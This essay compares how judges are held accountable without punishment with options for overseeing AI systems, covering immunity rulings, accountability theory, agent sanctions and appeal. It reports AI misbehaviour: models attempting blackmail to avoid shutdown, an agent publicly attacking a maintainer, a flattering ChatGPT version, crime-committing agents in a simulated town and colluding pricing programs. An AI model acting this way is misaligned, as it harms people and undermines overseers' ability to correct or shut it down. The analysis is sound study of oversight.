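# Holding decision makers accountable without punishment: what the discipline of judges offers AI oversight

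## How judges are protected from punishment, and what accountability means without it

Judicial accountability is the set of arrangements through which judges answer for how they do their work. Judicial independence is the freedom to decide a case without pressure from governments, litigants or the public. The two are in tension because the most familiar way to hold officials accountable for bad decisions is to punish them, and most legal systems largely rule that out for judges. A federal judge in the United States who misreads a statute and costs a company a fortune keeps her post, her salary and her savings. Yet few lawyers would call her unsupervised. A president and the Senate vetted her before she took office, she must leave a case if she has a stake in it, and she normally has to explain her rulings, which colleagues and lawyers read and another court can overturn.

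AI systems now draft, recommend and sometimes make decisions about people. Their operators can switch them off at will, but researchers disagree about whether any penalty can deter them. If judges behave well chiefly out of fear, little of judicial discipline will carry over to such systems. More of it might if judges behave well because others correct their mistakes, show them what they got wrong, or chose them carefully.

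A trial court hears evidence, finds the facts and applies the law to them, and its order binds the parties. The losing party can usually appeal to a higher court, whose judges look for errors and either affirm the decision or reverse it, meaning they replace or annul it. Judges explain their reasons in an opinion, and a higher court's opinion is a precedent that the courts below it must follow. Jurisdiction is a court's legal power over a kind of case or person. In the US federal system, district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals (the circuits) review their decisions, and the Supreme Court is the highest court.

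### Tenure, salary, immunity and removal

Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal judges hold office "during good Behavior", which in practice means for life, with no retirement age. According to the Federal Bar Association's *When Federal Judges Are Impeached*, the framers borrowed that phrase from the Act of Settlement of 1701, in which Parliament gave English judges their protections.

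Article III also forbids Congress to cut a judge's pay while she stays in office, so Congress cannot punish an unwelcome ruling that way. It can still refuse a pay rise and let inflation reduce the real value of her salary. Alexander Hamilton justified the ban in *The Federalist* No. 79 (1788): "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will."

Judges created their own immunity from damages case by case; it is not in the Constitution. A person whom a judge has wronged cannot sue her for money, even if she acted maliciously or exceeded her authority. In US law the only exceptions are when her act was not judicial or she clearly lacked all jurisdiction. A lawyer could therefore sue a judge for punching him in the car park, but generally not for wrongly jailing him for contempt (defying a court).

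Only Congress can remove a federal judge. The House of Representatives impeaches, or formally charges, the judge, and the Senate holds a trial and can convict by a two-thirds vote. The official list, the Federal Judicial Center's *Impeachments of Federal Judges*, begins with John Pickering of New Hampshire, whom the House impeached in 1803 for mental instability and intoxication on the bench. Ballotpedia's *Impeachment of federal judges* gives a total of fifteen impeachments. The Senate convicted eight of the judges and acquitted four, and the other three resigned before it reached a verdict.

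*Impeachment* (Luther, 2026), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, sorts impeachment cases by offence and places those of Samuel Chase, James Peck and Charles Swayne under abuse of official power. The Senate acquitted all three. Chase, a Supreme Court justice, was charged with conducting trials in an arbitrary and oppressive way, and his case is about as close as Congress has come to removing a judge for judging badly. *Rescuing Judicial Accountability from the Realm of Political Rhetoric* (Geyh, 2006) finds that a settled practice emerged from this history. The House was at first willing to infer a bad motive from a bad ruling, but the Senate insisted on separate evidence of the motive, and the House eventually accepted that requirement.

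England and Australia protect judges in much the same way. In each country, both houses of Parliament can vote to remove a senior judge. The UK Parliament last used this power in 1830, against the Irish judge Jonah Barrington. Neither country gives judges life tenure, though. They retire at 75 in England and at 70 in Australia's federal courts.

### Two recent rulings on immunity

Australian judges' immunity from being sued had a gap until February 2025, when the country's highest court closed it. For centuries nobody could sue the judge of a "superior" court, such as a state supreme court, but it may have been possible to sue the judge of an "inferior" court, and inferior courts hear most cases, as the University of Melbourne's *Should you be allowed to sue a judge* points out. The court closed the gap in a case whose facts reflected very badly on the judge.

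Mr Stradford (a pseudonym) was in a property dispute with his wife, and Judge Salvatore Vasta of the Federal Circuit Court had ordered him to disclose financial documents. In December 2018 Vasta convicted him of contempt and sentenced him to twelve months in jail, mistakenly believing that another judge had already found the contempt at an earlier hearing (Davison and Manera, 2025). Stradford served six days. An appeal court set the contempt order aside in February 2019. Stradford then sued, and in 2023 a federal judge awarded him more than A$300,000, including A$50,000 in exemplary damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. QLS Proctor's *Judge wins immunity bid in High Court* (2025) reports that the exemplary damages were to "deter any repetition" of such an abuse of power.

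The High Court of Australia overturned the award. According to the court's summary, *Commonwealth of Australia v Mr Stradford (a pseudonym) & Ors* (2025), a case also cited as *Queensland v Stradford*, judges at every level are immune from civil suit over anything they do in the exercise, "or purported exercise", of their judicial function. The word "purported" matters because the court agreed that the imprisonment order was invalid. Stradford also could not recover damages from the governments whose guards and police had held him, because those officers had a duty to carry out an order that appeared valid. He had won his appeal and had spent six days in custody under an order with no legal force, but no one owed him compensation. Some Australian lawyers concluded that complaints against federal judges need a better process, and the Law Society Journal's *How do we hold judges accountable*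 called for one that is more independent and transparent.

In August 2026 a litigant asked the federal district court in Nevada to hold a state judge liable because, he alleged, she had relied wholly on artificial intelligence to decide a matter in his case. He argued that a ruling made without any human discretion is not a "judicial act", and that a judge who hands over all of her decision-making acts in the clear absence of jurisdiction. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit in *Phillips v. Parlade*. US courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether it is a normal function of a judge, whether the events took place in chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case then before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with her in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is plainly a normal function of a judge, and nothing in the complaint suggested that the act was not judicial.

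As the law professor Eugene Volokh stressed when he reported the decision at Reason, the court held that the suit would fail even if the allegation were true, without finding that it was. Immunity depends on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how she arrived at it, so it covers her ruling no matter who or what did the reasoning. The litigant could still take the point to a state appeal court or to the state's disciplinary body.

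### What can still happen to a judge

Judges can still be punished. Many American state judges stand for election. Law360's *Florida Justice Holds Seat Amid Calls For Removal* reports that Justice Carlos Muñiz of the Florida Supreme Court kept his seat in a November 2026 retention election, in which voters decide whether a sitting judge stays, although editorial boards around the state had called for his removal. Judges who hope for promotion can be denied it. Criminal law also applies to all judges, and juries convicted the federal judges Harry Claiborne of tax fraud and Walter Nixon of perjury before Congress impeached them. EBSCO's *Impeachment of judges* adds that judges in trouble often resign before an impeachment can begin, so the figure of fifteen understates how many have lost their posts.

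Fellow judges can also act under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The judicial council of a circuit, a body made up of its judges, may stop assigning new cases to a colleague "on a temporary basis for a time certain", but it may not remove her. The Act excludes complaints about the merits of a ruling.

The hardest test of this power is the case of Pauline Newman, now 99, a respected patent judge whom Ronald Reagan appointed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 1984. In 2023 her court's council suspended her from hearing cases during an investigation into her fitness to serve. She refused the neuropsychological examination the council wanted and offered reports from doctors she chose herself. The council renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025. Newman argued that a suspension renewed every year until she gives in amounts to removal, and that only Congress can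 remove her.

The Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability, a national review body of seven judges, rejected that argument in March 2026. The judges reasoned in *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026) that judicial power belongs to courts, not to individual judges. Newman still had her title, salary, courthouse office and a law clerk, and the council had let her finish her existing cases. The judges accepted the latest renewal as "temporary" because the council had weighed substantial new medical evidence before it acted, so the matter could still have ended. They conceded that they might have viewed this renewal differently if they had already reviewed and upheld the previous one.

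On 15 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Newman's separate lawsuit (Brittain, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear bid by suspended judge*). In August, Chief Justice John Roberts moved the misconduct proceeding to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta. The order became public only on 6 October, and two days later *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot* (Perez, 2026) described her as still fighting the suspension. The transfer may break the deadlock, since Newman has always said she would take the tests if another circuit's council chose the doctors. It also addresses an objection in Fix the Court's *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024), which argued that the people who work most closely with a judge should not decide whether she has misbehaved. A Republican member of the House has introduced a bill to limit such suspensions, according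 to Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*.

Newman's argument has some force, whatever its standing in constitutional law, because a judge with no cases has lost most of what makes the job worth having. But even by her own account, nobody suspended her for deciding a case wrongly. A sanction, in the sense that matters for accountability, is a penalty that someone imposes on a decision maker because of what it decided. Prison for perjury and suspension for refusing a medical test are not sanctions in that sense. Federal judges are strongly protected from punishment for their decisions, but much less protected from punishment for their other conduct.

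### The case for the protections, and the complaint against them

The usual defence of judicial immunity starts from the fact that the people suing judges would often be those disappointed by their rulings. In its full judgment in Stradford's case, the High Court of Australia adopted an earlier explanation by Chief Justice Murray Gleeson, who said that immunity is not a privilege for the judge's private benefit. Gleeson relied on Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court, who had written that judges must often disappoint people's most intense desires. If judges were personally liable for mistakes, she argued, the "resulting avalanche of suits" would give them strong reasons to avoid any ruling likely to get them sued.

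A judge who fears reprisal ends up favoring whichever party can carry it out, so shielding her from punishment protects the fairness of her decisions as well as her comfort. Suppose she must decide between a bank and a tenant, and the law is unclear. The bank can afford to sue her for years if she rules against it, but nothing will happen to her if she rules against the tenant. A penalty meant for wrong decisions then becomes a penalty for decisions against the richer party. The threat of dismissal has the same effect when the government is a party to the case and also controls the judge's post. Even an honest judge may give in to such pressure when she is tired.

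The Australian judges gave two further reasons for immunity. It stops a losing party from even alleging that fear of a lawsuit swayed the judge, and it stops them from reopening a decided case by suing the judge.

This shows that penalties distort judging when disappointed litigants and politicians control them, not that every penalty does. Geyh makes roughly this point when he argues that accountability can serve independence, since a judge who risks impeachment for taking bribes is freer of the people who might bribe her. He divides accountability into institutional (how the courts run as a branch of government), behavioural (how judges conduct themselves apart from their rulings) and decisional (the rulings themselves). He objects only to direct political accountability for competent and honest error. Honest error is hard to tell from a deliberate grab for power, and Geyh would presume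 honesty unless there is direct evidence against it. His opponents saw less need for caution. In 2005, federal judges declined to order the reinsertion of a feeding tube for Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whom most of her doctors described as being in a persistent vegetative state. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee then said that the proper questions were "how do we punish and who does the punishing".

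Bernstein (2025) makes a different complaint in *Judicial Accountability*, that courts escape the accountability they demand of others. American judges have been taking authority over regulatory statutes away from government agencies, partly on the ground that agencies are unaccountable. Bernstein finds that agencies do better than courts on every count she examines, including the range of information they take in and the explanations they owe the public. Perhaps most seriously, agencies have ways to notice the effects of their rules and adjust them, whereas a court that decides a regulatory case has no regular way to learn what followed. She grants that written reasons, precedent and appeal do some good, but thinks they give courts good aspirations without much real capacity for accountability.

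Her comparison covers only federal regulatory statutes, so it leaves open how well courts answer for decisions such as prison sentences, where an appeal deals directly with the person affected. She wants Congress to create an office that would track the effects of judicial decisions and bring them to the judges' attention, and she does not propose to fine or dismiss anybody.

### Explaining a decision and paying for it

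Whether Bernstein's proposal counts as accountability depends on how the word is defined, which is disputed. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and "the actor may face consequences". In an appeal, the actor is the trial judge and the forum is the higher court, though the trial judge explains her decision beforehand, in the opinion, and does not appear for questioning.

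The last part of the definition causes the difficulty. Bovens agreed with those who hold that accountability requires some possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is merely handing over information. But he chose the softer word "consequences" because "sanctions" sounded too formal and purely negative. The political theorist Mark Philp disagreed in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), arguing that an official is accountable if somebody can require her to explain and justify what she did, whether or not that person can also punish her. Bernstein's definition mentions people who can "evaluate, influence, or override" a judgment, but it does not mention sanctions.

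The British political scientist Vernon Bogdanor distinguished explanatory accountability, the duty to give an account of what one has done, from sacrificial accountability, the duty to give up one's post over it. A minister owes both. In a 2007 paper on their own accountability, the senior judges of England and Wales accepted that they owe explanatory accountability, but denied that a judge could owe sacrificial accountability for her decisions and remain independent.

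Much of the disagreement is about whether accountability requires a consequence for the decision maker or only for the decision. A life-tenured judge who suffers nothing when a higher court reverses her ruling has been held accountable for it only in the second sense. That sense fits judges better, and it makes accountability a relation in which a decision maker must explain its decisions to someone who can question them, judge them and act on the judgment. An obvious objection is that such a judge could explain herself, lose on appeal and keep making the same mistake until she retires, and it seems odd to call that accountability. Whether she would keep making it is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the oversight affects her.

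### Four channels

Suppose a tribunal judge denies a woman a disability benefit because he finds that her savings are over the limit. He has counted money she holds in trust for her grandson, which the rules exclude.

She appeals, and a higher tribunal annuls the refusal and awards her the benefit with arrears. This is correction, which changes the wrong decision whatever happens to the person who made it. She would get her money even if the judge had since retired or died.

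Now suppose he is still at work, reads the higher tribunal's opinion, sees that he had misunderstood the rule about trusts, and gets the next such claim right. This is learning, a change in later decisions that happens because someone has shown the decision maker what was wrong. Alternatively, he knew the rule but had stopped bothering to check, and he starts checking again when he discovers that the tribunal's president counts reversals and consults the tally when recommending people for promotion. This is deterrence, because he changes his later decisions to avoid a bad consequence to himself. Finally, the president might leave him alone and send all claims involving trusts to a colleague who practised benefits law for ten years. This is selection, controlling decisions by choosing who makes them.

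Learning and deterrence are easy to confuse because both can lead to fewer mistakes about trusts. One way to tell them apart is to remove one of them. If the judge receives the opinion privately, with no tally and nobody watching, any improvement is probably learning. If a reversal is added to his tally and nobody tells him the reason, any change is probably deterrence, and it may be for the worse. Refused claimants appeal, but suppose the benefits agency seldom contests an award. A judge who only wants a better tally can then get one by granting nearly every claim. Learning can also go wrong, if he concludes that trust money never counts, but it gives him no reason to prefer the wrong answer.

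The channels also depend on different conditions. Correction requires nothing of the decision maker, but someone else must be able to spot the error and replace the decision. Learning requires a decision maker that can understand and remember a reason. Selection works only if those who choose can predict how a candidate will decide. Deterrence works only if the decision maker cares what happens to it, and whether an AI system does is disputed.

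## Whether an AI system can be punished

A penalty could hurt a judge, but the law protects her from nearly all penalties for her decisions. An AI system has no such protection, and its owner can retrain or withdraw it at any time without a hearing or a stated reason. But a penalty may not hurt it. It has no salary or career to lose, and nobody knows whether it minds being switched off.

Most of the dispute is about AI agents, programs built on a language model that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as running an online shop or processing benefit claims. People have delegated work like this to other people for centuries, and the law of delegation relies heavily on penalties for agents who betray or neglect the person they work for.

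### The case that penalties fail

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that each of those penalties depends on something an AI agent may lack. Fines deter people who value money, prison deters people who value their freedom, and a bad reputation deters people who would be ashamed of it or lose business because of it. AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how taking either away would deter them. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

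An engineer could give an agent a motive to avoid punishment by making it care about money, but Kolt thinks this would backfire and make the agent more dangerous. An agent with its own money to protect has a conflict of interest whenever it handles somebody else's, and the law of delegation exists largely to control that conflict in people. An agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down by its operator, and shutdown is one of the main ways to stop an agent that is doing harm.

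Kolt also doubts that bad motives are usually the problem. A chief executive who enriches herself at the shareholders' expense knows what she is doing, but a customer-service agent that gives a traveller the wrong refund policy has probably met a situation its training did not cover. A penalty might make a person try harder, but it cannot supply the correct policy. The tribunal judge who misread the rule about trust money likewise needed somebody to show him what it required.

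In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no reform could make an AI system punishable. They analysed fifteen papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, looking for conditions that make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. One of these is "sanction incapacity". An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued, fined or imprisoned, and it is not a natural person, so it cannot bear blame. They see a more basic problem too, which is that a sanction cannot affect something that is unable to understand or experience consequences. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner.

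Nguyen and colleagues counted eight passages in which professionals asserted in interviews, without giving a reason, that an AI system cannot be sanctioned. They found no such passages in the papers. The legal part of the claim is also weaker than it looks, because legislatures can create legal persons, as they did long ago with companies. The dog is an awkward example for the remaining part, about experience, because owners change dogs' behavior with treats and scoldings even though nobody can sue a dog.

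### The case that they work

Two law professors and a philosopher, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), deny that experience matters. In *How to Count AIs*, they start from the premise that a useful agent pursues a goal and works around obstacles. If a software tool is missing, it looks for another. If the computer is slow, it moves the work elsewhere. A legal penalty is one more obstacle to such an agent. Suppose an agent that runs a shop could raise profits by breaking into a competitor's database, but the law would then take more from the shop than the break-in had earned. A competent agent that knows this will leave the database alone without having to feel fear, just as a bacterium steers away from a toxin without being afraid.

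The argument holds only if the penalty falls on whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a world in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will change what Betty does. AI agents are harder to tell apart than twins, because they can copy themselves, split a task among the copies and vanish when it is done. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, with its own money that a court can seize. Every agent needs computing power, which costs money, so a threat to the company's money also threatens the agent's goal, whatever that goal is.

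This is close to the arrangement Kolt warned against. Arbel and colleagues reply that capable agents will seek resources anyway, and that it is safer for them to hold those resources where a court can find them. They also consider the fear that an agent would behave well only until it was strong enough not to. They answer that other A-corps, which profit from trade and order, would help restrain it, but that is a lot to expect of companies run by AI agents.

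There is some evidence that current models act as if they had something to lose. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A threat of shutdown can evidently affect what a model does, but these models responded by attacking the people who made the threat. Kolt worries about this kind of response, because the more a threat can influence an agent, the more reason the agent has to disarm whoever is making it.

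The theory also fits a shop better than a tribunal. A fine reduces profit, which is the goal of the shop's agent. The goal of a system that decides benefit claims is less clear. If the goal is to decide correctly, a penalty for errors adds nothing, because an error already defeats that goal. If the goal is something else, such as clearing the queue, a penalty may well work, but only as it does on a judge who cares about nothing except how often his decisions are reversed.

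### Sanctions in a simulated town

Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin published a much larger test, *Guardrails Between Agents*, on 30 November 2026. They built a simulated town, let AI agents commit crimes in it and compared two ways of stopping them. They ran the town 79 times in four studies, pre-registering each one by fixing its hypotheses and methods before the main runs began.

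The researchers modelled the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which ten agents running on the language model Grok had turned violent and died out within four days. The new town also had ten Grok agents, each with a written character profile. Each simulated hour, every agent took a turn, in which it could work, talk, vote, recharge its energy, punch or intimidate another agent, steal, or set fire to a building. The researchers rewarded crime by, for example, giving an agent 80 points of Influence, which determined its wages, for intimidating someone.

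Under prevention, software checked every action and blocked the four crimes before they took effect. Under deterrence, the crime went ahead, a victim or witness could report it, and the town punished the offender if the report was proven. An offender lost 210 points for an act of intimidation. The researchers tested two kinds of proof. With witness proof, an accurate report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales clear up that type of crime, which is 30 per cent of the time for a punch. With a signed record, every action left a digital entry that nobody could alter, so every accurate report succeeded.

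Under prevention, no crimes occurred in any of the eight runs in the first two studies, and the software refused 124 attempts. This result was almost guaranteed, since a refused action cannot become a crime. Under deterrence, the town at first had more crime with sanctions than without any enforcement, but agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, the researchers let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about one crime in three.

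| Third study, five main runs for each kind of proof | Witness proof | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports filed | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven, each leading to a sanction | 21 | 36 |
| Sanctions after which the same agent offended again | 18 | 31 |
| Crimes by agents other than the main offender | 28 | 11 |

One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, so the offender typically committed another crime on its next turn. Only eight sanctions had no further crime after them, and seven of those came just before the run ended. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

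Anchor's behaviour is weak evidence that AI agents in general ignore punishment, because its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and, in its reasoning, it counted a report as more conflict rather than a loss. Arbel and colleagues could fairly claim this as support for their theory that a sanction deters an agent only if it sets back the agent's goal. With a third of crimes reported, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected loss from an act of intimidation at about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, against a gain of 80, so a perfectly calculating agent would also have continued. Even with certain proof, the agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of these acts for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

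Another result is harder to reconcile with Arbel and colleagues' argument. In the second study, the researchers ran some towns in which Influence had no effect, which removed much of the reward for crime. Crime was lower in three of the six comparisons and higher in the other three. If the agents had been weighing the advantages and disadvantages of crime, it should have fallen more consistently.

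The other nine agents are the best evidence for deterrence. They committed 28 crimes with witness proof and 11 with the signed record, which resembles the familiar finding that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. But the two groups had also read different instructions. One prompt told the agents that a reported crime "is always proven", the other only that it "may be proven", so the wording may have caused the difference rather than the proof. The second study also suggests that the wording mattered. Agents other than Anchor committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with the signed record, but only 28 reports were proven in ten runs across the two towns with sanctions, and so few punishments can hardly explain the drop. A language model told that a reported crime is always proven may also commit fewer crimes because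 it takes this as a hint about what the prompt's writer wants, rather than because it is deterred.

The study has other limits, most of which Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one version of Grok and no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting. Each run lasted two or three simulated days, and each condition had only three to five main runs, too few for significance tests. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the system of rules that blocked the crimes, so they had an interest in prevention doing better than punishment. They tried to limit bias by pre-registering the studies, reporting every run and publishing their code and data. They also cite an earlier simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents that expected harsher punishment committed fewer crimes in one-off decisions. Telling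 an agent about a penalty can apparently change what it does, but there is much less evidence that punishing it changes its later behavior.

### Retraining, restriction and withdrawal

Anchor's creators could probably have stopped its crimes by deleting a sentence from its profile. The blogger Andy Masley would say that this is all anyone should want. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, he disputes a popular slogan, apparently from an old IBM presentation, that a computer can never be held accountable. He thinks people who repeat it mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees with that, but says social punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and often a clumsy one. A boss cannot rewire the brain of an employee who keeps giving wrong answers, but he can do roughly that with software, and he can also record everything the software does.

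Masley is right that oversight does not need suffering, but his comparison to brain surgery makes retraining sound more exact than it is. Developers usually change a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and they cannot choose what the model learns from this. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but still does so in the bedroom. They also mention a version of ChatGPT that learned that pleasing answers earned rewards and became so flattering that it encouraged users in dangerous ideas.

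Engineers call a low score a penalty, which makes retraining sound like punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists retraining among the possible sanctions for agents that collude, along with taking away their tools and excluding them from the market. It describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues on pricing programs that learn by trial and error. Without a penalty, the programs learned to keep prices high even though they had no agreement. The researchers then penalized programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell as they increased the penalty, and almost disappeared at the highest levels.

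That penalty worked where Anchor's failed because it changed the program itself. Chica and colleagues put it into the formula the program uses to update its estimate of what each price is worth, whereas Anchor's sanctions took away points and left both the model and the profile unchanged. A pricing program does not have to foresee the penalty or mind it, and if its operator stopped the training and dropped the penalty, the program would go on charging the lower price. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call this kind of punishment conditioning and distinguish it from legal punishment. It is closer to learning than to deterrence, but it teaches the program less than a judge learns from reading an appeal court's opinion, because the program can learn from a score that something was wrong but not why.

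Withdrawing an AI model can be selection rather than punishment. Masley imagines a company with 20 million representatives. It finds that a few are giving customers terrible advice, so it kills them all and brings in better ones. With people that would be an atrocity, but a company that replaces a faulty chatbot does much the same thing. Although an employee who merely lost a job this way would feel punished, a company may withdraw a model simply to give its customers better answers, without seeking retribution or trying to warn other models.

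The test that separates these measures from punishment is whether they would still make sense if the system never found out about them. Withdrawing a model passes, and so does restricting one. For instance, cutting off an agent's access to a bank account protects the money whether or not the agent knows. The software that refused crimes in the simulated town also passes, and amounts to correction before the wrong decision takes effect. A fine fails because it can deter only an agent that knows about it.

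These substitutes also have drawbacks. Kolt points out that withdrawing an agent can be very expensive when important work depends on it. Withdrawing a model that decides a thousand kinds of claim well and one kind badly would be hard to justify, and its operator may be tempted to tolerate the errors. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can slightly alter a banned model and release it under a new name, and nobody has settled how much a model must change to count as a different one.

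### Punishing the company, and what the public wants

A fine costs a company money even if its AI system is indifferent to punishment, so courts and regulators can target the developer who trained the system or the deployer who put it to use. Masley gives the example of a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He thinks human drivers probably kill far more animals over the same distance, but many of them drive off before anyone reads the number plate, whereas Waymo paints its name on its cars and stands to lose a lot from even minor bad publicity. Ungless and colleagues cite a civil ruling that made Air Canada as responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot's answers as for that of its website. They regard the airline's defence as attempted "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from an outcome it is responsible for.

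Judges have no close equivalent to the people who build and run an AI system. The law school that taught a judge and the president who appointed her are not liable when she gets a case wrong. Even the governments whose officers jailed Mr Stradford owed him nothing. AI oversight can therefore use deterrence in a way that judicial discipline mostly cannot, because fear of liability gives the people responsible for an AI system a reason to correct its errors, retrain it or replace it.

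Arbel and colleagues accept this but think it is not enough. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. They ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. Nguyen and colleagues describe a real case involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to a widely used software library, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

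Holding the company liable can also bias an AI system's decisions, much as liability would bias a judge's. If claimants can sue over a wrongful refusal and nobody sues over a wrongful award, the company has a reason to train its system to approve claims. Immunity protects judges from this pressure, but the system is still exposed to it through the company that trains it.

Punishing the company may not satisfy the people who were harmed, either. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 US residents about harm done in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person. On a four-point scale, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the person. Yet most participants doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or give anyone retribution, and they did not want to let it own the assets that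 a court would need to seize. They did think it could learn from its mistakes. Participants who believed more strongly in deterrence or retribution were keener to punish a machine, but those who believed more strongly that it could reform were not. This counts against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that people may be after reform.

The survey is five years old, and its participants had not yet lived with today's chatbots. Still, people do seem to want to punish computers. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had cheated them would get less, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. The researchers warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what victims want and what the law can deliver, and they quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's view that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied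 by someone else's punishment.

If she is right, Masley's account is incomplete, because punishment also does something for the victim. But courts have always had a satisfaction gap too. Stradford won his appeal, and nothing happened to the judge. Legal systems tolerate such outcomes because the alternative is considered worse, and people who want better AI decisions may have to tolerate them too.

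### The objection from independence

Legal systems deliberately leave judges unpunished to keep them independent, which is an obvious reason to distrust the comparison with AI. Nobody wants an AI system to have that kind of independence. Its operator should be able to overrule it, retrain it or shut it down, and a system that resisted would be dangerous. It therefore seems perverse to copy the methods of an institution that deliberately limited its own power over the people it oversees.

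The objection is right about tenure, because the reasons for protecting judges do not justify giving a model a fixed term or a right to keep deciding. It is also right that some limits on judicial discipline should not apply to AI oversight. For example, American judicial councils must ignore complaints about the merits of a decision, but an AI system's operator has no reason to do so.

Courts oversee judges without punishment because the law forbids it. The operator of an AI system may have to do without punishment because the system does not respond to it, or because making the system respond would be dangerous. In both cases the remaining tools are correction, learning and selection, and whether they work does not depend on why punishment is unavailable. Courts have relied on them for a very long time.

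A judge's independence includes freedom from control and freedom from pressure by people with a stake in the case. Only the first is unwelcome in an AI system. If an AI system decides a woman's disability claim, she has good reason to want it protected from such pressure. She would not trust it if the agency that pays the benefit could quietly retrain it whenever it granted too many claims.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues staged something similar in their fourth study. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, put one organisation in charge of the platform and scripted that organisation to cheat. The platform upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints and all 55 of the false accusations that the cheating organisation made against its rivals' agents. When every organisation could check the record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. The researchers had built the town so that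 this would happen, so the result is more an illustration than a discovery of what happens to punishment when an interested party administers it.

There may be a case for giving AI systems some of the security that judges have, though for the sake of safety rather than independence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that define each model. Arbel and colleagues report that one of its reasons was the safety risk from models that act to avoid shutdown. A model that loses less when its developer retires it has less reason to resist. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise will have this effect only if the model's goals belong to the weights rather than to a single conversation that is about to end.

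## How appeal disciplines judges

Appeal is the main way legal systems correct a judge's wrong decision without punishing her. The evidence is mixed on whether appeal also makes her a better judge, by teaching or frightening her.

### From the trial court to the court of appeals

Suppose a delivery driver sues his employer in a US federal court for unpaid overtime. The judge, sitting without a jury, finds that he worked 50 hours a week. She refuses to hear a witness whom his lawyer named after the deadline. She also holds that the overtime statute does not cover drivers like him, so he loses.

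The losing party has to bring the appeal, normally within 30 days of the final judgment, because the higher court does not look for mistakes on its own. They usually have to wait for that judgment even if the ruling that decided the case against them came a year earlier. Some losing parties cannot appeal at all. American prosecutors, for example, cannot appeal a jury's acquittal even if they think it was wrong.

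In an appeal, three judges read the papers, the exhibits and the transcript. They may hear the lawyers argue, but they hear no witnesses, and the driver cannot add a payslip that he found after the trial. If his lawyer didn't object to a ruling at trial, he has generally lost the right to complain about it.

The standard of review sets how wrong the trial judge must be before the appeal judges may overturn her ruling, and it depends on the kind of ruling. The meaning of the overtime statute is a question of law, which the appeal judges consider afresh ("de novo"), giving her reading no special weight. The number of hours he worked is a question of fact, and they may overturn her finding only for clear error, which the Supreme Court defined in 1948 as a "definite and firm conviction" that the finding is mistaken. They must therefore let it stand even if they would probably have settled on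 45 hours themselves. Her ruling on the late witness was a matter of case management, on which reasonable judges differ, so they ask only whether she abused her discretion by choosing something outside the reasonable range or by applying the wrong legal test.

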